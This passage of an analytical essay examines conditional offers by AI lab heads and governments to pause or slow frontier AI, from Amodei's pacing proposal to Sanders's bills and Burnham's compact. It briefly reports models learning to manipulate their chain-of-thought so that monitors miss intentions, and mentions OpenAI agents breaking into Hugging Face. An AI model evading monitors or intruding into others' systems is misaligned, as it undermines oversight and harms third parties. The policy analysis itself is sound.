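An offer can be sincere despite distrust. Countries negotiate arms control with their enemies, and a state that fears a rival's weapons has good reason to want both sides to stop building them. Export controls may also make a pause more attractive to China. If China expects to fall further behind each year, it would do better with an agreement that freezes the gap at six months than with a race in which the gap grows to nine. On this view, export controls and the offer of a pause are parts of the same strategy.

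But that strategy works only if China gains something by agreeing. Amodei wanted the United States to pursue coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so pausing apparently would not get the controls lifted. China would be agreeing to stay behind, without the chips to catch up if the pause collapsed, and to let foreigners inspect its labs. In return it would get a halt to American progress, which is worth a good deal, but its leaders would have to believe the halt was real. A clearer offer would state which controls the United States might relax, and after how many months of verified restraint. When a reporter asked about the December post, China's foreign ministry answered with a general call for global governance, according to The News International.

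### The share sale and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, between the September essay and the December post. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out in September that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. The company was preparing for the share sale, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and estimated its total potential market at more than $30 trillion.

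The suspicion is that a leader gains from any rule that keeps companies in their present order. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant to reassure labs that nobody would lose ground by being careful, but preserving commercial advantage would benefit the leading company most.

Amodei complained that Anthropic had been accused of hype and "regulatory capture" (shaping the rules to suit itself) for supporting regulation. In November he replied that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. That month the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, had rejected the same charge when critics made it about the January essay, and thought Amodei felt a genuine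 obligation to describe what he believed was coming.

The timing gives the critics only limited support. Telling investors that the industry should slow down is not an obvious way to raise a company's share price, although warning that its products are dangerously powerful can also work as advertising. Amodei made his strongest statement about a pause after the sale, when he no longer needed to attract buyers, but he still runs a company whose shareholders can lose money if it stops.

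Ojha defends Amodei's sincerity, and Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But Karpf questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and an executive's honesty is not a reason to let it do so. Amodei's proposals partly meet this objection because they would bring in outside evaluators and give the government power over training.

A global pause would fit both Anthropic's stated fears and its commercial interests, since it could keep selling some of the best existing models while no rival trained a better one. His support for a pause is therefore poor evidence of whether the fears or the commercial interests matter more to him. An offer that required Anthropic to give up its competitive position would be better evidence, such as a promise to stay paused for a fixed time while verified rivals caught up.

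## Statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, the day Amodei published it. Two days later Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI model development at Microsoft, called on the labs to coordinate. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that three chief executives wanted a global slowdown. But none of the four said how far his company would slow down or which rivals would have to join first, though some had been more specific earlier in the year.

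### OpenAI's view that governments should set the pace

OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) argued that decisions about the pace of AI should be made by democratic governments and "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

The law that OpenAI proposed in the same paper would not have let the government slow any AI company down. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty. Outside assessors would also report regularly on how much AI was speeding up its own development. The government would therefore learn a good deal about the pace of AI but would need another law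 to change it. OpenAI argued that a new institution should build expertise before taking on more duties. That approach is sensible, but it left the power to slow AI with the companies, and OpenAI had said they should not hold that power alone.

Six days later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). They accepted that labs are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, writing that commercial and national competition is hard to escape. However, their first goal for OpenAI was an automated AI researcher, and they thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that alignment research (work on making AI try to do what people want) needs this help, but an automated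 researcher would also speed up the frontier development they wanted the world to be able to slow.

Altman repeated the appeal to governments at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on June 17. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders, according to MEXC's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman tells G7 to ‘not cede responsibilities’* (2026). In a Financial Times article two weeks later, he proposed an international forum led by the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that the forum would set standards and give AI technology to the countries and companies that followed its rules. Access to the technology would give a country without its own frontier labs a reason to accept limits, but China would have much less reason to accept them, since Chinese models are only months behind.

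### What Altman said about slowing down

In late July, after "Pacing the Frontier" came out, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", which he thought was "in everyone's interest". On the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities, Axios reported. In both remarks he spoke about what everyone might need to do and named no action by OpenAI.

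Altman went a little further on September 11, the day before Amodei's essay. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Oreskovic (2026) reported that Altman wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside and that he suggested a coordinated plan might be coming soon.

In a post on September 12, Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in the preceding weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

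Altman's "We will do the same" is the only definite promise in the four September endorsements. He made it within hours of Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, which shows that one lab's unilateral step can quickly draw a similar promise from a rival. But evaluators only observe, so OpenAI could admit them and keep its promise without slowing down. The promise matters for a slowdown mainly because rivals would need someone inside OpenAI to confirm that it was happening.

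Over the next few days, Altman said the shift towards safety would have a downside, but one worth accepting to keep confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). He also said safety must come before business pressure in determining how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026)). In October he called a voluntary accord between the labs and the White House "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed (Stan's *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (2026)).

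Altman did not say in any of these remarks what OpenAI would do if Anthropic and Google slowed down. Amodei had just proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, so Altman could have named a limit that OpenAI would accept.

### Pachocki's hope for voluntary slowdowns

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on September 6, six days before Amodei's essay, gave OpenAI's most detailed argument for slowing down, and its reasons were technical. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions.

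Pachocki wrote that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He saw possible remedies, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, but he believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

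Pachocki concluded, "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace," until the labs had common safety bars, meaning minimum standards that a lab must meet before it continues. This statement does not commit any lab to slowing down. Pachocki also wrote in the essay that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". That promise does not depend on what rivals do, but he set no threshold for "as needed".

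The essay also gives reasons for OpenAI to carry on. Pachocki thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was that people will need them for defence, for example to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. He said OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he did not think that greatly speeding up AI research was the right choice for the field as a whole. This describes a prisoner's dilemma in which OpenAI is a participant. A lab head who accepted the argument could consistently offer to pause or slow down if rivals did the same, since the reason for continuing is that others do.

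Pachocki was more specific about enforcement. He wanted widely mandated safety bars that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. That goes beyond OpenAI's June paper, in which the government's evaluator could only make recommendations.

Three days after Pachocki's essay, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made parts of it company policy. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and offered to start building voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support". He also wrote that when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, OpenAI "will slow or stop the development or deployment" of systems it can't adequately safeguard.

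Lehane's promise is firmer than Pachocki's, though OpenAI would still judge for itself whether a risk was unacceptable. Lehane said the Preparedness Framework already required OpenAI to stop in such cases. But the framework also lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, so the promise depends more on competitors than it sounds. A rival's decision to pause does not tighten OpenAI's limits.

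### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

On July 14, half a year after he told Bloomberg "I think so", Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. The AI industry would provide most of the money.

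The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any organisation whose model scored above certain thresholds would count as a Frontier Lab. At first, these labs would voluntarily submit new models up to 30 days before release, for tests of abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons. Once the tests worked well, models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could take stronger measures, including "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

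This would solve two problems that most conditional offers leave unsolved. The benchmarks would determine which rivals count, and a single body would address all the labs at once, so none would have to go first. But Hassabis did not explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what the labs would have to slow, or what would happen to a lab that refused.

The body's ordinary powers are also poorly suited to a slowdown. They apply when a lab wants to release a model, but a lab in a race can keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. Hassabis wanted the rules to cover models from every country, but a Chinese lab that did no business in the United States could lose little by failing the test. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that within 18 months, dangerous capabilities could be available in open models that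 no government controls.

He also said that the heads of the other major labs agreed "at a high level", and he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that by August other AI leaders had endorsed the framework, but no formal agreement to slow down existed.

Despite their high-level agreement, the leaders disagreed about who should be able to block a dangerous model. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to stop unsafe models. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body whose tests would eventually become compulsory. In its June paper, OpenAI left the final decision with the developer. Only a body with some power over unwilling labs could reliably enforce a slowdown.

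Hassabis replied briefly to Amodei on X in September, writing that "the direction is correct" but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). He had worked through more of those details in July than the other three leaders had, but he did not promise that Google DeepMind would slow down if the details were settled.

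### Musk's three words

Musk said "Dario is right" but did not specify which of Amodei's proposals he meant, and he made no promises for xAI. Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI.

The endorsement was consistent with Musk's earlier statements. In 2023 he signed the call for a six-month pause while setting up his own lab, and later said he would pause very advanced AI if he could. In 2026 he led a company that could have made a conditional offer, which weakened the excuse that he had no power over the matter. The endorsement still has some value, because Musk will find it a little harder to argue that a slowdown is pointless if a later agreement needs xAI's signature.

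### Microsoft's promise to stop

In December 2025, nine months before Amodei's essay, Suleyman made a much stronger statement, telling Bloomberg's Mishal Husain, "We won't continue to develop a system" if it might escape human control. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reported that he thought everyone should hold this view but called it "kind of a novel position in the industry at the moment".

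Suleyman's promise to stop depended on the danger of the model, like the pauses that Alaga and Schuett describe, and not on what rivals did. He named no test for that danger, and Microsoft would be its own judge. It is also unclear how early Microsoft would stop. Suleyman called containment and alignment "red lines" for *releasing* superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, so a company could respect those lines and still train a system that it did not know how to control.

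In September 2026 he instead told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that "now's the time for coordination", which he said meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He would not say whether Microsoft was involved in any safety pact. He said embedded evaluators had remained an idea for years because somebody would have to find a neutral third party, define what the evaluators would do, choose a starting date and settle the details with regulators. On the same day Microsoft published a code of conduct for developing its models, which puts human control first.

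At the end of November, Suleyman told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) presented this as advice to all AI companies. The statement is a weaker commitment than the one he gave Bloomberg, because he said "we should not" instead of "we won't", and "we" might now mean the whole industry. Neither statement commits Microsoft to stopping if its competitors stop.

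### Where the four September endorsements differ

The table covers the statements of September 12 to 14 and also draws on any plan that a speaker or his company had already published.

| Question | Altman | Hassabis | Musk | Suleyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who speaks, and whom can they bind?** | The head of OpenAI | The head of a lab that belongs to Alphabet | The head of xAI | The head of model development at Microsoft |
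| **What act?** | Admitting evaluators | None | None | None promised; urges disclosure |
| **Whose matching act?** | Nobody's, for the evaluators | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| **How would anyone check it?** | Evaluators inside OpenAI | The standards body, in the July plan | Not stated | Disclosure to third parties |
| **How long?** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
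| **What is written or begun?** | A post on X and OpenAI's policy papers | A post on X and the July plan | A post on X | A code of conduct |
| **Is law needed?** | Yes, though labs can start without it | Later, after voluntary testing | Not stated | Not stated, but regulators would help settle the details |

The four leaders disagree most about who would slow down. Altman's "we" could mean OpenAI, the American labs or everybody. Under Hassabis's plan, the slowdown would cover every lab above the benchmark thresholds. Musk deferred to Amodei's essay on this question. The coordination Suleyman asked for was only disclosure, which all the labs could provide without slowing down.

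Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not join them. Fortune reported on September 16 that he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, because market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe. Competition punishes a company whose product harms its own customers, but it works less well when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or when a disaster would be too large for any company to pay for. Holmes, in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*, called Zuckerberg's view "subtle disagreement", but any offer that requires every major American lab to slow down fails if Meta refuses.

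### Does an endorsement without terms change anything?

The argument for making these statements is that they let rivals know a deal is possible. Whether that helps depends on each company's incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a rival's offer to pause makes no difference.

Such statements can matter under Trust, where racing alone scores only 2 because uncontrolled AI would ruin the winner too. A joint pause still scores 3, a joint race scores 1, and pausing alone scores 0. If a lab thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. A lab that put the chance of its rival pausing at 40 percent before September 12 and at 60 percent afterwards would have good reason to switch from racing to pausing. Pachocki's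 view that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously suggests that he sees the payoffs more like this.

Even then, a lab that plans to race gains by talking about a pause, since it scores 2 if its rival believes the talk and stops, but only 1 if the rival races. Rivals should therefore give more weight to promises that an insincere lab would dislike making. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is one of these, because the evaluators might catch OpenAI racing, whereas an insincere lab could say "Dario is right" without that risk.

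Concern about antitrust law could also be an innocent reason why Altman and Hassabis named no joint limit. The Business Times noted that nobody knew whether antitrust enforcers would allow labs to coordinate their pace, and a detailed public offer to competitors looks more like a deal than a general remark does. Antitrust is a weaker explanation for why they did not say what their own companies would do alone, since Felstead sees little legal risk in a voluntary pause.

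Sceptics reply that the labs' behaviour did not match their statements. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observed that the people warning of catastrophe were also racing to make AI more powerful. In June, OpenAI filed to go public at about the same time as it called for a body that could slow AI down, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*.

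Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). The same week, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported several measures, including independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. He also endorsed four California bills and said the company had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

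Bores and Lehane could both be right if OpenAI fought an early version of the Massachusetts bill and supported a later one, or if it changed its mind. The California endorsements are modest evidence of a real change, though all four bills had already passed the legislature and none would slow frontier development. OpenAI's response to a bill that would slow development would be better evidence of whether the company meant what Altman wrote on September 12.

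## American and British officials and legislators

The lab heads who wanted a slowdown repeatedly asked governments to arrange it, because a government can make every lab in its country stop at once. President Donald Trump refuses to slow down, saying America is ahead. Vice President JD Vance has publicly questioned whether China would stop too. Senator Bernie Sanders wants America to stop without waiting for China. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on principles that don't require anyone to stop.

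### Who can bind a country

A chief executive can halt a training run the same day they decide to, but a politician needs legal power over companies that may not want to stop. A vice president or a single senator doesn't have that power. An American president can direct federal agencies by executive order but generally needs a law from Congress to forbid private companies to train models. A president could try to stretch an existing emergency law to cover this, but the labs could then sue.

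The United States can make promises to other countries in several ways. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses. The president can also sign an agreement alone, but the next president can drop it, and it gives the government no new power over companies. Even a treaty may not last. In 2019 the United States left its 1987 treaty with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles.

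In Britain, the government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and then ratifies it, unless the House of Commons votes to delay it. A treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament passes an act, so a British promise to halt work at Google DeepMind would almost certainly need legislation, which a prime minister with a secure majority can usually pass.

Congress could also tie an American pause to China's conduct without a treaty. In the Tariff Act of 1890, it told the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from countries whose tariffs on American products he found unreasonable. The Supreme Court upheld this provision in *Field v. Clark* (1892). A hypothetical AI law on the same pattern might require training runs above a certain size to stop 30 days after the president certifies that China has stopped its own, and let them resume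 if he withdraws the certificate. Such a law would specify who must act, what they must do and for how long, but a president who didn't want a pause could withhold the certificate.

An official's offer is harder to make than a chief executive's, but more valuable. A law could require both Anthropic and OpenAI to stop, so Anthropic would not have to trust OpenAI to do so. A government can also offer China things that no lab controls, most importantly access to advanced chips.

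### Vance's question

In May 2025 Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He said Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

Vance made only part of a conditional offer. He gave a reason not to stop alone, which would no longer apply if China verifiably stopped too, but he didn't say that America would stop in that case. Amodei supplied the other part when Douthat interviewed him nine months later, saying he would welcome a slowdown on both sides.

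Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a race between America and China leads to disaster. Some people who had hoped the scenario would persuade the White House thought his answer showed it had failed, since he still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose an arms race. Others were encouraged that a vice president had treated a pause as conceivable after Washington had spent a decade thinking about technology as a contest with China. The second reading fits his words better, because if he had ruled out a pause, he would have had no need to ask what China would do. His answer is still weak evidence about American policy, since he was responding to an interviewer and would not make the decision.

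### Trump refuses because America is ahead

Trump clearly rejected a slowdown. In September 2026, within two days of Amodei, Altman and Musk calling for one, he told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He added that America was leading China and that "negative forces" should not be raising such concerns (The Sentinel, *Donald Trump dismisses AI slowdown calls*, 2026). He also repeated that the United States must keep its lead (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026).

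Trump took the same position at the United Nations on September 22, saying the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He promised to lead "safely and responsibly" and to have the Department of Justice watch AI. The department can prosecute companies that break existing laws, but no federal law limits how fast a lab may develop its next model.

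Trump then spent three days in talks with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. On September 26, just after the talks ended, he said that America "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said of working with China on AI, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes him comparing the warnings about AI to global warming and the Russia investigation, both of which he calls hoaxes.

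Trump's reasoning in these remarks differs from that of the other refusals that cite rivals. He objected to slowing down because America is ahead, whereas Vance worried that China would carry on if America stopped. A Chinese offer to stop could not remove Trump's objection.

A country that is ahead in AI can agree to a matched pause and keep its lead. If American labs are six months ahead when both countries stop, they are still six months ahead when both start again. The lead is a reason to refuse only if the country is about to win something with it. Trump sees the race that way. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him telling the UN, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins."

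The argument also depends on his view of the danger, which he appears to put near zero. On that view, a joint pause would delay the benefits of AI while preventing little or no harm. Lab heads who hope the United States will negotiate a pause with China would therefore need to convince him that the technology is dangerous before any Chinese offer could matter.

His remark about not wanting to "integrate" may also rest on a misunderstanding. He added that a leader doesn't open things up to the other side, which sounds like an answer to a proposal to share technology. Two countries can limit the size of training runs without sharing models, although inspectors would have to see some of what happens in the data centres.

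### What the labs signed at the White House

Three days after ruling out brakes on AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

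Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits and says the signatories left open the possibility of putting them into law later. "Morally binding" means that nobody can sue over a breach. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

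None of these promises requires a company to pause or slow down. A company could pass every audit while training new models as fast as its chips allowed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The American companies' promises also don't depend on what Chinese labs do.

The accord's signatories are more notable than its terms. Meta signed, though two weeks earlier Zuckerberg had seen no need for an industry-wide slowdown. xAI's owner also signed, though xAI had stayed out of the employees' letter in July. Every big American lab will apparently sign the same document if the president asks and signing doesn't make any of them fall behind its competitors. If the auditors turn out to be independent and get real access, a later agreement could use them to confirm that each lab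 had slowed.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that restraint should be voluntary. This approach has some advantages. The labs know their own models better than any agency does, a voluntary step needs no vote in Congress, and Felstead thinks a lab that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk. But every lab is already free to slow down, and that freedom doesn't resolve the prisoner's dilemma they face. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected the week before the accord that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported.

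### Sanders's two bills

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has gone furthest towards an actual halt. He introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in March, after announcing it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In September he and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, followed it with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

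| | March bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| **When it starts** | On enactment | At once |
| **When it ends** | When Congress has passed new laws on AI and one of them ends the moratorium | For the pause, when a new Department of AI has its staff and has set rules |
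| **What China must do** | Nothing | Nothing, on the sponsors' account |
| **How the government enforces it** | Reports, subpoenas and inspections by the energy secretary | Federal approval of advanced systems, and up to 20 years in prison for violations |

No clause in the March bill starts or ends the moratorium according to what another country does, even though Sanders used conditional offers to argue for it. According to the bill's findings, Hassabis would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, also cites both remarks.

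The bill also falls short of a pause on frontier AI. It would stop companies from adding computing power, but they could keep training new models with the chips they already had. To end the moratorium, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers, and protect communities from higher electricity bills and environmental damage, and a supporter of the bill might care about only one of these aims.

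The section on exports does include a reciprocal condition. The United States would stop selling chips and computers for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without laws "comparable" to the ones that would end the moratorium. That gives other governments a reason to act, which Amodei's plan for China lacked. But a country would qualify by passing laws on safety reviews, workers and data centres, without halting any training. The section would also keep existing controls on sales to China, so China could comply and still not get the chips. It makes no exception for allies, so Britain would also lose access until it had comparable laws.

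The September bill is closer to what the pause campaigners want. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. The 2023 letter asked for a halt above GPT-4 without specifying a number of operations.

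The permanent ban is less precise. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, applies it to AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A court might well decide that the best models of late 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks. The ban would then cover products that millions of people use, which most supporters of a superintelligence ban probably don't intend.

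The sponsors present the bill as a way of holding the labs to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier statements by Meta that it would "stop development" and by OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology outpaced their ability to keep it safe. In February, Anthropic dropped a similar promise it had made in 2023. The companies had promised to stop when a model became dangerous, whatever rivals did. A law would make such a stop compulsory for every American lab, so none could say that its American competitors were carrying on.

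A compulsory American pause would not bind China, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose such a pause without an international agreement. To address this, the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and the United States would use export controls to prevent anyone else from building it.

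How much the objection matters depends on how long the pause lasts. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but those agencies already existed. A department that had to hire experts and write rules for a new technology would probably need more than a year. That is longer than America's estimated lead of four to nine months, so under Amodei's rule, the bill would pause American AI for too long unless China slowed too.

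Sanders could reply that Chinese labs would also slow down to some extent, since they learn partly from American models. He could add that if nobody can control superintelligence, being second to build it is no great loss. Under those payoffs, which Roussel and colleagues call Trust, an American pause would give China a good reason to stop. But pausing would be a risky way to find out whether China sees the payoffs the same way. A reciprocal clause would be less risky. Congress could start the pause at once and require a vote after six months on whether to extend it, with a report on whether China had stopped its largest training runs.

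Some lab employees support the bill anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Fortune gave the bill long odds of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the bill showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy, even if it went nowhere. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless they pass first.

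### Members of Congress who want a deal with China

During Xi's visit in September, Sanders asked Trump to cooperate with the Chinese president in limiting AI and banning superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the same day for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported.

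Khanna's request is more modest than a ban but addresses a harder problem, which is how to confirm that China has stopped. Almost every conditional offer from a lab head requires such confirmation, and none of the labs can arrange inspections in China. If the two governments began by inspecting each other's labs for compliance with basic safety standards, they would learn whether inspection works before either had to stop anything. Like Gottheimer in August, Khanna was asking for the means to carry out a joint slowdown, but he did not propose that America stop if China did.

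### Burnham's line in the sand

Speaking at the United Nations in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards". Trump had rejected global control of AI a few hours earlier. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* described the two men as on a collision course.

His warnings had become more urgent by November 30, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. He said that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people couldn't fully understand or be sure of controlling. Countries must therefore agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027,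 and he wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Burnham didn't conclude that the first guardrail implies a stop, though it arguably does, since a lab that can't tell when its system is going wrong would have to halt until it could. If he believes that self-improving AI is a "dangerous tipping point", it is odd that the compact would not make labs slow down as they approach it.

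Burnham also did not offer to restrain AI development in Britain. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. He also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. These unilateral steps are useful, but they don't require any British lab to change what it does. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, which makes British legislation dependent on other countries for now.

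Britain has something to offer because Google DeepMind is based in London. Burnham could promise a law requiring DeepMind to pause if the United States and China imposed the same requirement on their labs. Google might move the work to California, but labs there would have to pause too. Britain would give up little by making this promise unless the others agreed. The promise would also give Hassabis, who spoke to Burnham two days before the committee hearing, the international backing he had told Bloomberg a pause would need.

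Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, writes that Burnham wants Britain "in the driving seat" for an important year in AI regulation. As chair of the G20, which includes both America and China, Burnham can put AI at the top of the agenda. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could keep any limit on the pace of AI out of the Manchester Compact. G20 declarations also have no legal force, so signing the Compact would not oblige him to pass a law.

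## Chinese officials and scientists

Vance asked whether China would pause if America did. Chinese officials have often said that people must keep AI under control. In the statements that come closest to answering Vance, they neither promise that China would slow down if America did nor rule it out.

The Chinese government could keep a promise to pause or slow frontier AI more easily than the US government. Since 2023, companies have had to file their chatbots with the authorities and assess the chatbots' security before offering them to the Chinese public. The government could order DeepSeek, Alibaba and every other Chinese lab to stop a training run, whereas an American president would probably need a vote in Congress to do the same. But only China's top leadership could make that decision, and most public statements come from spokespeople, who repeat agreed policy.

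### Ding Xuexiang on brakes

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at Davos in January 2025, a year before Hassabis and Amodei discussed a slowdown there. He compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't confidently press the accelerator without trusting the brakes. He warned that disorderly competition between countries would be a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted countries to agree on rules through the United Nations.

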